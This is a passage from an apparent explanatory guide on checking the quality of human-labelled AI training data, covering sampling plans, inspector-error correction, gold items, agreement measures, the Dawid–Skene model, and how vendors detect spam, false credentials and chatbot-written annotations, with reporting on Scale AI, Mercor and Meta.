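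This matters when a vendor advertises its acceptance rate. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026), a company post from June, states that the AI labs it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. The post does not define acceptance or give the number of items the labs inspect or the number of errors they tolerate. If every batch had the same error rate, 97% acceptance would imply about 6% errors under the 20-item check and 1.9% under the 226-item check. These checks are only illustrations, and the labs may well inspect much more strictly, in which case 97% would be an impressive result.

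The figure could also be an average over very uneven work, with 97% of the data nearly perfect and 3% useless. It also doesn't cover everything a buyer needs, since Scale acknowledges that a dataset can have gaps even when every label is right. To interpret the percentage, a prospective buyer would have to ask for n, c and the number of batches it covers.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, took effect in November 2025. It requires providers of AI services to manually check a sample from each batch of labels meant to teach a model a task, and to have the batch labelled again if the content is inaccurate. Read literally, this means that a single wrong label in the sample fails the batch. The clause sets no sample size, however, so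 a provider can reduce the amount of relabelling it has to do by inspecting fewer labels. A provider that inspects 20 labels will pass a batch with 1% errors 82% of the time, while one that inspects 226 will pass it only 10% of the time.

### When the inspector is wrong

The arithmetic so far assumes that the inspector is always right. Suppose 8% of the labels in a batch are wrong, and the inspector catches 60% of them but also marks 1% of the correct labels as wrong. The apparent error rate is then 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 5.7%. Inspecting more labels the same way will only give the buyer a more precise estimate of 5.7%, not of the true 8%.

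Such an inspector also weakens the acceptance plan. A batch with 5% errors appears to have about 4%, which raises its chance of passing the 226-item inspection from the 20% the buyer accepted to 46%.

If the buyer knows how often the inspector errs, it can correct the estimate:

true error rate = (apparent rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (5.72% − 1%) ÷ (60% − 1%) = 8%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for tests in which one AI model grades another's answers, and the algebra is the same for a human inspector.

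To estimate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, the buyer gives the inspector labels already known to be right or wrong, including a good number of wrong ones. If the inspector catches 18 of 30 wrong labels, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 77%. In the formula, a catch rate of 41% gives a true error rate of 11.9%, and 77% gives 6.2%. The corrected figure of 8% is therefore much less certain than it looks, even before accounting for sampling error in the batch inspection.

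With fewer known errors, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a model that checked whether recommended titles were in a shop's or film site's catalogue. The film data had only 3 known examples of titles outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The formula is also unstable when the inspector can hardly tell correct work from incorrect work. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the denominator is then close to zero, so small errors in the inputs cause large changes in the result.

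The same paper describes an alternative for a buyer with a cheap inspector and an expensive but reliable one. The cheap inspector checks a large sample, and the reliable one rechecks a random part of it. Suppose the reliable inspector finds 7.5% errors in the rechecked part, where the cheap one found 5%. If the cheap one finds 5.7% in the rest, the buyer can estimate the error rate as 7.5% + (5.7% − 5%) = 8.2%. A refined version multiplies the adjustment in brackets by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The method requires no separate estimate of the catch rate, but it does depend on the reliable inspector's judgments being correct.

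Hiding the vendor's label until the inspector has chosen one also helps, because an inspector who sees the label first may be inclined to agree with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges a similar flaw in its own check, where the form people used to label items also showed the model's verdict.

### What a sample can miss

Bad labels often come in clusters, because one annotator misunderstood a rule or one long document confused everyone. Clustering does not bias the estimate if the buyer draws labels individually from the whole batch, but it makes the estimate less reliable if the buyer draws them in groups to save effort. In the batch where 50 annotators each label 20 items and three of them make all 60 errors, a buyer who picks 11 annotators at random and inspects all 220 of their labels has a 47% chance of missing all three and finding no errors. With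 226 labels drawn individually, the chance of accepting a batch with 6% errors is at most 7%.

Inspectors sometimes have to sample labels in groups, for example when they must read a whole conversation to judge any label in it. Klie and colleagues advise treating the larger unit as the item, so that a sentence with any wrong label counts as one wrong sentence. Inspectors can also keep the individual labels but calculate the margin of error from the groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for comments on 82 scientific papers. It redrew 82 papers at random from the original set 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the corrected rate each time. It also varied the estimated accuracy of the classifier that compared the comments. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

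Even a properly drawn sample can miss one annotator's bad work. A batch of 1,000 items with 20 errors meets the 2% limit and will almost certainly pass, even if all 20 errors come from one person who got every item wrong. The buyer can find such annotators only by recording each annotator's results across several batches.

Rare but severe errors are harder to catch. If 3 answers in every 1,000 are harmful and the annotators mark all of them as harmless, a random sample of 226 has a 51% chance of containing none of these mistakes. Such a sample contains fewer than one harmful answer on average, so it cannot show whether annotators found 90% of them. The buyer could draw a second sample from answers that mention weapons, self-harm or other dangerous subjects, and report its error rate separately. The buyer would still need the ordinary sample, since some harmful answers will contain none of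 the expected words. For labels meant to make a model safer, the Chinese standard requires at least one auditor to review and approve every item, rather than only a sample.

These calculations don't apply if the vendor chooses the sample. A vendor that had carefully reviewed half the batch could offer the buyer 226 labels from that half, and every one might be correct. The buyer should have the complete batch before drawing item numbers, so that the vendor cannot improve the selected labels. Software that searches for likely mistakes helps find labels to correct, but Klie and colleagues warn that an error rate calculated from the items it flags is biased.

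Finally, inspecting a sample of delivered items can show whether those items are right, but not whether others are missing. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a check that covers both. The project needed annotators to draw boxes around about a million objects in satellite images. From each batch, experts took six areas of one square kilometre and labelled every object in them from scratch. A batch passed if the annotators had found at least 95% of the objects the experts marked and at least 75% of the annotators' boxes matched an expert's. Failed batches went back for repair.

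Six squares would typically have contained about 4,000 objects. Even with a sample that large, the batch could have passed if the annotators did poor work only in crowded ports and none of the squares showed a port.

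## Hidden test items and agreement between annotators

A batch inspection can miss a bad annotator, so the buyer or vendor has to check each annotator throughout the project. They can mix in gold items, whose answers they already know, or give the same item to several annotators and compare the answers.

### How gold items work

The medical AI company Qure.ai hired three people to transcribe calls to a health hotline in Mozambique, translate them into English and record facts such as the diseases mentioned. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, by the company's engineer Khan, describes how it checks their work. Each batch of 30 recordings includes 3 gold ones, which doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator have already annotated. Nothing in the queue distinguishes these from the rest. A program compares the annotator's version with the trusted one and keeps a running average for each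 person. Any call that trusted people have fully annotated can serve as a gold item, so the company doesn't maintain a list of them, and the supply grows as the doctors work.

Three in 30 is 10% of the work. Tseng and colleagues recommend at least 5%, and more if the annotators are inexperienced or if many items need no label, because it is then hard to tell whether someone is paying attention. They also advise adding new gold items regularly. The labelling vendor Appen recommends 50 to 100 per job in *Test Question Best Practices*, its advice to users of its software, and notes that an annotator sees each one only once. At a rate of 5%, 50 gold items last one annotator for 1,000 items of work and 100 last for 2,000, after which the annotator has to stop or continue untested.

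Gold items drawn at random from ordinary work may include too few examples of a rare answer to test whether annotators recognise it. Suppose 5% of the answers in an order are harmful, and an annotator marks everything harmless. On 20 random gold items, she will score at least 90% about 92% of the time. Appen advises balancing the correct answers, so that half the gold items would be harmful and she would score 50%. But if gold items are 5% of the work and half of them are harmful, about a third of the harmful answers she sees will be gold. An observant annotator could learn to take extra care over harmful answers. A compromise is to include 4 harmful answers in every 20 gold items. The annotator who marks everything harmless then scores 80%, and only about one in six of the harmful answers she sees is gold.

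The buyer also has to decide whether to tell annotators how they did on gold items. Feedback teaches them the rules but reveals which items were gold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* compared five ways of improving work on tasks that need unequal amounts of effort, including bonuses, pay that varied by item and splitting the task into parts. Only gold items that gave workers regular feedback improved quality. Hidden gold items measure annotators' usual quality more accurately, because annotators treat them like any other work. A project can use gold items with feedback for training and keep a separate hidden set for monitoring.

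### What a pass mark catches

Suppose an annotator must get at least 18 of 20 gold items right. If she labels 80% of items correctly, her chance of passing is the sum of her chances of getting 18, 19 and 20 right:

190 × 0.8^18 × 0.2^2 + 20 × 0.8^19 × 0.2 + 0.8^20 ≈ 21%

By the same calculation, an annotator who is 95% accurate fails about 7.5% of the time. With 100 gold items and a pass mark of 90, the weaker annotator passes only 0.6% of the time and the better one fails 1.1% of the time. However, if gold items are 5% of the work, the weaker annotator will have labelled 1,900 ordinary items by the time she has done 100 gold ones, and got about 380 of them wrong. It makes sense to test new annotators heavily, perhaps with 20 gold items in their first 100, and to reduce the rate once they have a track record.

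Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An annotator who is 95% accurate and takes the 20-item test every week for ten weeks has a 54% chance of failing at least once and a 17% chance of failing at least twice. A failed test is therefore a reason to check the annotator's ordinary work before deciding anything. Masakhane, a research community that works on African languages, suggests in *Annotation Quality Control* that projects may remove annotators who repeatedly fail and should review the work those annotators have already delivered.

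Labels are easy to score because they are right or wrong. Qure.ai scores a transcript by the number of characters an editor would have to change, and uses a model to judge whether a translation means the same as the trusted one. For extracted facts, an annotator who finds two of three symptoms gets partial credit. The system averages the three scores for each recording. An annotator who gets perfect scores for the transcript and translation but only half the facts right still averages 83%, so a buyer should also look at the separate scores.

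### Leaked and mistaken answers

Annotators who talk to one another can share the answers to gold items. If an annotator who is 80% accurate learns 10 of the 20 answers, she needs only 8 of the other 10 to pass, and her chance of passing rises from 21% to 68%. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes a setting that hides both the correct answer and the fact that the item was a test. This makes it harder to compile a list of gold items, but annotators may still recognise an item that looks different from the rest. The buyer can look for leaks by comparing scores on new and old gold items, and by comparing an annotator's gold score with her error rate in random inspections. An annotator who scores 98% on gold items but gets 12% of her other labels wrong can probably tell which items are gold.

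The expert's answer is sometimes wrong. If one of the 20 gold items has the wrong answer, the chance that a 95%-accurate annotator fails rises from 7.5% to 24%. With two wrong answers it is 57%, and annotators who share the expert's mistakes are the most likely to pass. Gold items taken from published datasets can be wrong too. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) describes the case of TACRED, a collection of sentences labelled with the relations they describe. Its makers inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Researchers who later checked every item put the figure at 23.9%.

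Annotators may notice a wrong answer before the buyer does. Appen's software lets them contest a test item and pauses the job if too many people miss and contest the items. If the buyer then corrects an answer, the software recalculates everyone's score, and annotators who failed because of the error can return. Qure.ai freezes a copy of the answer when a test item enters a batch, so a doctor who later fixes a typo doesn't change earlier scores. Freezing protects annotators from arbitrary changes, but a frozen mistake would keep counting against people who were right. The buyer could freeze answers by default and rescore everyone openly when an expert confirms an error.

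### Agreement corrected for chance

Gold items require someone who knows the answers. Comparing annotators with one another does not, but the buyer has to pay for every extra label. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators agree, which can make them look much better than they are. Suppose annotators A and B each label the same 1,000 answers and each flag 50 as harmful, but only 20 of those are the same:

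| | B says harmful | B says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says harmful** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **A says harmless** | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 answers, or 94%. Yet B flagged only 20 of the 50 that A thought were harmful.

Much of the agreement could be luck. If both annotators flagged 5% of the answers at random, they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. They would therefore agree on 90.5% without reading a word. Luck leaves room for another 9.5 percentage points of agreement, and A and B achieved 3.5 of them. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is this fraction:

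kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

A and B disagree on 6% of the answers. Together they gave 2,000 labels, 100 of them "harmful". Two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ about 9.5% of the time. This is the expected disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.095 = 0.37.

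Alpha and kappa are nearly equal when two annotators use each label at similar rates, as here, but they can differ widely when the rates differ. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes them as mathematically equivalent for two annotators who choose between categories and skip no items. But if A flags 100 of 1,000 answers and B flags 500, including all of A's, kappa is 0.20 and alpha only 0.05. This is because kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label rates, while alpha pools their labels.

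Klie and colleagues recommend alpha in almost all circumstances. It works with any number of annotators, handles items that some annotators skipped, and can treat near misses as less serious than large disagreements. On a five-point severity scale, for example, squaring the differences makes a disagreement between 1 and 5 count sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, agree that weighted coefficients like this may suit many tasks better, but warn that they make the result even harder to interpret.

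### Why fixed thresholds mislead

A contract that requires a "kappa of at least 0.8" uses the kind of limit that Klie and colleagues consider arbitrary and without theoretical foundation. A widely used 1977 scale by Landis and Koch calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff also suggested 0.8 as a standard for reliable data.

One reason is that kappa depends on how common each label is, as Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, pointed out. Suppose two annotators are each right 95% of the time on harmful and harmless answers alike, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa then varies with the mix of answers they receive:

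| Share of answers that are harmful | Raw agreement | Kappa | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | almost perfect |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | moderate |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | slight |

A vendor could meet the 0.8 requirement by asking for a larger share of harmful answers to label, without improving anyone's work. It could also choose another coefficient. James lists Gwet's AC1, which is designed to be more stable when one label is rare. For the 1,000 answers that A and B labelled, AC1 is 0.93 and kappa is 0.37. Both values are correct, so a contract that requires "high agreement" without naming the coefficient sets a very weak requirement.

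The 95% interval for A and B's kappa is wide, from about 0.24 to 0.49, even with 1,000 answers, because only 80 of the answers were flagged by one or both annotators. Klie and colleagues suggest at least 500 items as a rule of thumb, but that is for an expected agreement of 0.8 and a margin of error of 0.05.

The buyer can set a better target from its own pilot. If two experts who helped write the guidelines reach a kappa of 0.50 on a set of answers, a vendor whose annotators reach 0.45 on the same set is doing well. The buyer should also look at each label and each pair of annotators separately. Artstein, in a chapter on agreement studies, warns that an overall coefficient can hide differences between annotators and between easy and hard items. For A and B, agreement is 97% on harmless answers and 40% on harmful ones. A buyer of safety data would worry more about the 40% than about a kappa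 of 0.37, and could explain it to the vendor more easily.

Even perfect agreement does not show that the labels are right. If all the annotators misread the rule on joking threats, kappa can be 1 while every such threat has the wrong label. This is why Khan's team chose gold items instead of agreement. Three people who mishear the same muffled word agree perfectly, and with so few annotators nobody is likely to notice the error. James adds that tight deadlines can raise agreement because people in a hurry make superficial judgments. A buyer who sees agreement rise after shortening the time limit should therefore check some of the answers.

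### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

When annotators disagree, the project usually still needs a single label. A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, even if one is much better than the others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They were working on patient records, but the same problem arises with labels.

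Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table with the chance of each response for each true label. One row might show that when an answer is harmful, Ana marks it harmful 95% of the time and harmless 5% of the time. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a labelling company's version of the method, sets out two steps that alternate. With a majority vote as the starting point, the procedure is:

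1. Take the majority's choice as a first estimate of each item's true label.
2. Use these estimates to work out each annotator's confusion matrix and how common each label is.
3. Use the matrices to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label the same 1,000 answers, half of them harmful. All three agree on 470. Ana disagrees with both of the others on 110, Ben on 210 and Carla on 210. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that each annotator is equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers, so that one accuracy figure describes their matrix.

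Measured against the majority vote, Ana is right on 890 answers, or 89%, and Ben and Carla are each right on 79%. Now take an answer that Ana marks harmful and the others mark harmless. If it is harmful, the chance of those three responses is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. Since the two labels are equally common, the probability that the answer is harmful is 0.039 ÷ (0.039 + 0.069), or 36%. The majority vote treated it as certainly harmless. Repeating the steps gives Ana more weight:

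| | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Carla's estimated accuracy | Probability that Ana is right when the others outvote her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the majority vote | 89.0% | 79.0% | 36% |
| After one repeat | 88.0% | 74.6% | 46% |
| After two | 88.3% | 73.2% | 50% |
| After three | 88.8% | 72.7% | 53% |
| When the figures settle | 95.0% | 70.0% | 78% |

The calculation, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", takes dozens of repeats here. The method ends up using Ana's label whenever the others outvote her. If the final estimates are accurate, about 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, compared with 111 under a majority vote.

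The method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose Ben copies every answer from Carla, who is still right 70% of the time. Together they form a majority on every item. Measured against that majority, both are 100% accurate and Ana is 68% accurate, and further repeats don't change these figures. The method keeps all 300 of Carla's errors and ranks Ana, the best annotator, last. If Ben and Carla both misread a rule, much the same happens on the items it covers. If all three misread it, the method has no disagreement to work with.

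Gold items can reveal the problem, because Ana would get about 19 of 20 right and Ben and Carla about 14 each. A buyer using the method should therefore enter the gold answers as known, rather than let a majority decide them too.

### What dataset builders report

To find out how often researchers use such checks, Klie and colleagues collected text datasets from the website Papers With Code, as it stood in November 2022, and kept those whose papers had appeared at leading language-processing conferences and journals. That left 591 papers. In 277 of them, nobody reported any human annotation, and in another 16 people had only validated automatically created data. The remaining 298 reported using people to label or write the data, and the shares below refer to those:

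| Reported practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Measured agreement | 52% |
| Checked the annotations in a separate step | 41% |
| Ran a pilot | 22% |
| Trained the annotators | 18% |
| Estimated the error rate | 18% |
| Used gold items | 9% |

About half of the papers that reported agreement gave the figure without interpreting it. Some described values below 0.3 as reasonable, and none gave a confidence interval. When researchers measured agreement on only part of a dataset, just over half of the figures came from 200 items or fewer. Only two papers used the Dawid–Skene model. A team that tried a method of this kind got better results from a majority vote, and Klie and colleagues describe majority voting as a strong baseline.

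The survey rated quality management as subpar in about 30% of the papers, meaning that the researchers had at most combined several people's labels. One person made all the ratings, in over 100 hours of reading, so there is no agreement figure for them, though he went through the papers several times to correct inconsistencies. The ratings also depend on what researchers reported, and some may have run pilots or trained annotators without mentioning it. On the other hand, the survey covered popular datasets from leading conferences, which are probably better than average.

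The survey covers little industrial data. Commercial labelling software has gold items built in, so vendors may use them far more often than academics do. But buyers have no published rate to rely on, so they should ask for each annotator's scores.

### The same annotator two weeks later

An annotator may also label the same item differently at different times. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to label 50 items from each of four datasets twice, two weeks apart. Thirty people began and 16 finished. On average, they gave the same answer both times on 74.2% of items, while pairs of annotators agreed on 66.7%. For offensive language, the figures were 74.4% and 68.3%.

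These rates are lower than a buyer should expect on ordinary work, because the researchers chose items on which the original annotators had disagreed. Two people with the same tendencies would agree with each other about as often as each would give the same answer twice. Inconsistency alone could therefore account for disagreement on 25.8% of the items, and differences between people add only another 7.5 percentage points. That gap was 6 points for offensive language and 14 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, although people usually think of the second task as more objective. With 16 annotators, these differences are only suggestive.

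A buyer can run the same test by putting 50 old items back into an annotator's queue without marking them as repeats. If the interval is too short, she may remember her answers. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which consistency fell as the interval grew, over days in one and up to a month in the other. They found only 56 papers that reported such a test in an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing.

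The direction of the changes helps explain them. Suppose an annotator changes 12 of her 50 labels. If 6 go from harmless to harmful and 6 go the other way, she may be careless or the items may be close calls. If 11 go from harmless to harmful, her reading of the rules has probably shifted between her earlier and later labels. Before blaming her, the buyer should check whether the guidelines changed in that time.

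### Disagreement that reflects real differences

Careful annotators can disagree because they see the same item differently. This is common in safety ratings, where people judge what is offensive or dangerous. James cites research that found large differences between countries in how people labelled English-language hate speech. Annotators who share a background may agree closely and still miss content that others would object to.

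Suppose 100 people rate a model's joke about a religion. Seventy call it harmless, and 30, most of whom follow that religion, call it harmful. A majority vote records the joke as harmless, the same label it would give a joke that all 100 people called harmless. James describes an alternative in which the developer keeps all the answers and trains the model on the 70–30 split. The case for this is that the split is part of what the buyer paid to learn. Discarding it erases the minority's view and trains the model to treat the joke as uncontroversial.

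But carelessness can produce the same split as real disagreement. If 60 of the 100 annotators click at random and the other 40 all think the joke is harmless, about 30 people will mark it harmful. A developer that trains on this split teaches the model to reproduce random clicks. The buyer still has to separate considered judgments from noise, whether or not it keeps the distribution of labels.

Gold items with uncontroversial answers are a good way to distinguish random clicking from sincere disagreement. With two labels to choose from, someone who clicks at random gets about 10 of 20 right, while someone who sincerely objects to a joke should do as well as anyone else on clear cases such as soup recipes and bomb instructions. Repeated items also help, because a random clicker gives the same answer again only half the time. Disagreements that follow annotators' backgrounds or recur on similar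 items are also unlikely to be random.

These checks are better at identifying careless annotators than at explaining why annotators disagree on a particular item. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is subjective if annotators disagree with one another but each stays consistent over time, and ambiguous or difficult if their own answers also change. To test this, two researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their agreement with each other was low, with coefficients from 0.02 to 0.47, and their categories did not explain how consistent the annotators were. A buyer can't yet rely on this scheme to decide which disagreements to keep.

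The buyer can decide whether it is asking a question with one correct response. "Does this answer break rule 3?" should have one, so if careful annotators are split, the buyer needs to improve the rule. "Would this joke offend you?" does not, so the split is the result. Even then, knowing that 30% of people object does not settle whether the model should tell the joke. The developer has to make that choice and should not leave it to a voting formula.

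Contested items also make bad gold items unless more than one answer counts as correct. Appen suggests, for example, accepting both answers for a tweet that one reader might call slightly positive and another highly positive. If the only accepted answer for the religious joke is "harmless", the 30 people who object lose points for their opinion. With enough items like it, a strict pass mark will remove them from the project. Agreement among those who remain will rise, and the buyer may mistake this for better quality.

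Keeping the distribution of labels is expensive because estimating it accurately takes many annotators. If 30% of people would object to an answer, 20 annotators give an estimate with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and 100 give one of about 9. At $3 per label, those estimates cost $60 and $300 per answer. A buyer could collect three labels for most answers and pay for 100 only when the three disagree. But three annotators would all call an answer that 30% of people object to harmless 34% of the time, so the buyer should also send a random selection of the unanimous answers to the larger group.

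## Finding spam, misrepresented expertise and machine-written work

Gold items and agreement measures test the answers but don't show who produced them. An annotator who pastes every question into a good chatbot may pass all the gold items and agree closely with colleagues who do the same. A buyer who paid for a cardiologist's opinion therefore needs other ways to check that a cardiologist gave it.

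Spam is work submitted without a real attempt at the task, such as gibberish or random clicks. A worker who misrepresents their expertise, such as a student who claims to be a lawyer, may work hard and still miss mistakes that a real expert would catch. Machine-written work is often the hardest of the three to find because much of it is good.

### Scale AI's work for Google

In June 2025, *Inc.* magazine published an investigation of Scale AI's earlier work for Google, just after Meta had paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale. Landymore's article for the news site Futurism, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays the findings, which are based partly on internal documents and partly on former workers' accounts.

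The documents describe Bulba Experts, a programme that was supposed to use specialists to train Google's models. For 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Supervisors were also advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT.

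The former workers, whom Landymore does not name, said that many spammers got paid, and that some who were caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a computer's location. A former manager of a review queue said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that Scale once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team.

Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This reply is consistent with the documents, since a vendor can receive a great deal of spam and deliver very little. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 submissions are spam. If the vendor's filter catches 80% of the spam and removes nothing else, 60 of the 760 delivered items are spam, or 7.9%. If it catches 99%, only 0.4% of delivered items are spam. Landymore's account does not give the share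 of submissions that were spam or the share that reached Google, so it shows that Scale had a serious problem with its workforce but not how much that problem affected Google. An article on HackerNoon, a technology site, quotes project logs about "transparently shoddy work that managed to evade detection", but does not establish whether that work reached a client.

Scale's efforts to remove workers who cheat may also have hurt honest people. Business Insider found 85 Scale documents that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the exposed files identified workers as cheating and recorded pay disputes and people "mistakenly banned".

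Doubts about Scale's data continued after Meta's investment. In August 2025 TechCrunch reported, citing unnamed people, that researchers in Meta's new superintelligence lab considered Scale's data low quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. A Meta spokesperson disputed that there were quality problems. The researchers were in a good position to judge, but without error rates nobody outside Meta can tell whether the data was wrong, too easy or just unsuited to their project. Briefly's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO*, a summary of another Business Insider story, reports Scale's claim that its data quality metrics were "at record highs" but does not identify the metrics. The criticism in that story came from the head of Mercor, a competitor.

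Meta later assigned some of this work to its own staff. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the company had drafted elite engineers to label data and that the 6,500-person unit was in open revolt. An employer knows who its engineers are and what they can do, but they may still be careless with work they resent.

### How many annotators use chatbots

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) produced the first widely cited estimate of language model use among crowd workers, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They reran an existing task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, asking workers to summarise the abstracts of research papers. They recorded keystrokes and trained a classifier to tell human text from synthetic text. Each method covers a weakness of the other. For example, keystrokes alone can't establish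 whether a worker wrote a pasted summary elsewhere or copied a typed one from a chatbot. Using both methods, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at around 30% on a summarisation task where workers had no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The machine-assisted answers were of high quality but resembled one another. A buyer that checks such a batch item by item could therefore find few errors and miss that hundreds of workers had submitted similar answers from the same chatbot.

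These percentages date from 2023 and describe a task that chatbots do well. Veselovsky and colleagues warned that they might not apply to other tasks, and a buyer can't use them to estimate what share of medical rubrics are machine-written today. Since then, models have improved and vendors have turned to expert work with explicit bans on AI. In September, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media. All three said that reviewers may not use AI, and two said that people had lost their places for using it. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", which is evidence that some contractors use AI despite a ban but doesn't show how many do. An internal document showed that projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, and even 200 dismissals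 from a project of 10,000 would be only 2%.

Two of the three worked for Mercor, which says it pays an average of $95 an hour, compared with roughly $30 at rivals, according to Briefly. Good pay evidently doesn't prevent the practice. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes an expert as soon as it confirms a violation. It did not tell him how it confirms violations or how often it has been wrong.

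Published percentages may not apply to a buyer's project, so the buyer has reason to measure its own. It could pay a random group of annotators to do some items on a supervised computer without internet access, then compare their answers, speed and scores with their usual work. If an annotator writes fluent legal analysis at home but can barely start one under supervision, the buyer learns more from that difference than it could from a chatbot detector. Nerves and an unfamiliar keyboard also affect performance, so the comparison is more reliable for the whole group than for one person.

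### Checking who did the work

An identity check compares the person at the keyboard with an official document, usually by a live photograph. It can stop one person from opening several accounts, but not from handing the work to somebody else once verified. The match can also fail for an honest annotator whose name has changed or whose passport photograph is old. The vendor also acquires copies of documents that would be valuable to thieves.

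A credential check is more useful if the vendor contacts the university or licensing body directly, because an applicant can forge a certificate. Honest applicants may still fail the check when a university is slow to reply or a foreign licence has no local equivalent. A short test in the subject lets them qualify another way, although it needs supervision for the same reason the work does. Some vendors use AI to interview applicants. Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026), a Hungarian report on a Guardian investigation, describes several rounds of AI-led interviews for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale. Several workers suspected that the interviews were also used as training data.

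Even genuine experts give poor answers outside their field, and clients sometimes ask them to work outside it. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed TechCrunch's report on internal guidance for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that rated answers by Google's Gemini. The contractors had been free to skip questions that required expertise they lacked, but new instructions told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of knowledge. Google responded that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. This defence is fair if the developer keeps the notes and uses those ratings only for style. If the developer merges them into one overall score, it can't tell a doctor's rating of a legal answer from a lawyer's.

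To find shared accounts, a vendor can look for logins from distant cities an hour apart, the same payment details on several accounts, or 20 hours of work a day. Couples who share a laptop, people who travel and people who use a VPN for privacy can also trigger these checks. Blocking a whole country is much less precise. If 10% of a country's 5,000 contributors are spammers, a ban removes 500 spammers and 4,500 honest people, and the Inc. report suggests that some of the spammers will return through a VPN.

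Biometric checks tie the work to a person more firmly. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a worker called Grace who began a night shift at the outsourcing firm Sama in Nairobi with a biometric check-in. One program tracked her attendance, and Meta's own system recorded everything from productivity to bathroom breaks. None of this would show whether she had read an item carefully. Grace also said that after journalists exposed the privacy problems of Meta's smart glasses, "they started looking for people who could have leaked the information". A worker who fears being identified as a source may also hesitate to report a bad instruction that the buyer needs to know about.

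### Checking how the work was done

Recording how long each task takes costs little and catches careless spam well. If an annotator must read two answers of 300 words each, at 250 words a minute she needs about 2.4 minutes to read them. Anyone who regularly chooses after 20 seconds is probably not reading. But a practised annotator may know from the first line that an answer breaks a rule, and one who drafts offline appears to finish in seconds. Annotators can also easily evade the check by waiting before they submit, and those who copy from a chatbot on an hourly wage have a reason to, since they are paid for the extra time.

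Keystroke records show pasted text and typing that is suspiciously steady from start to finish, which suggests copying because people composing an argument usually pause, delete and go back. Honest annotators also paste, for example from a word processor or a file of standard phrases. Dictation software, which some disabled people depend on, can look the same in the records. A vendor that disables pasting needs to make exceptions for people who rely on dictation.

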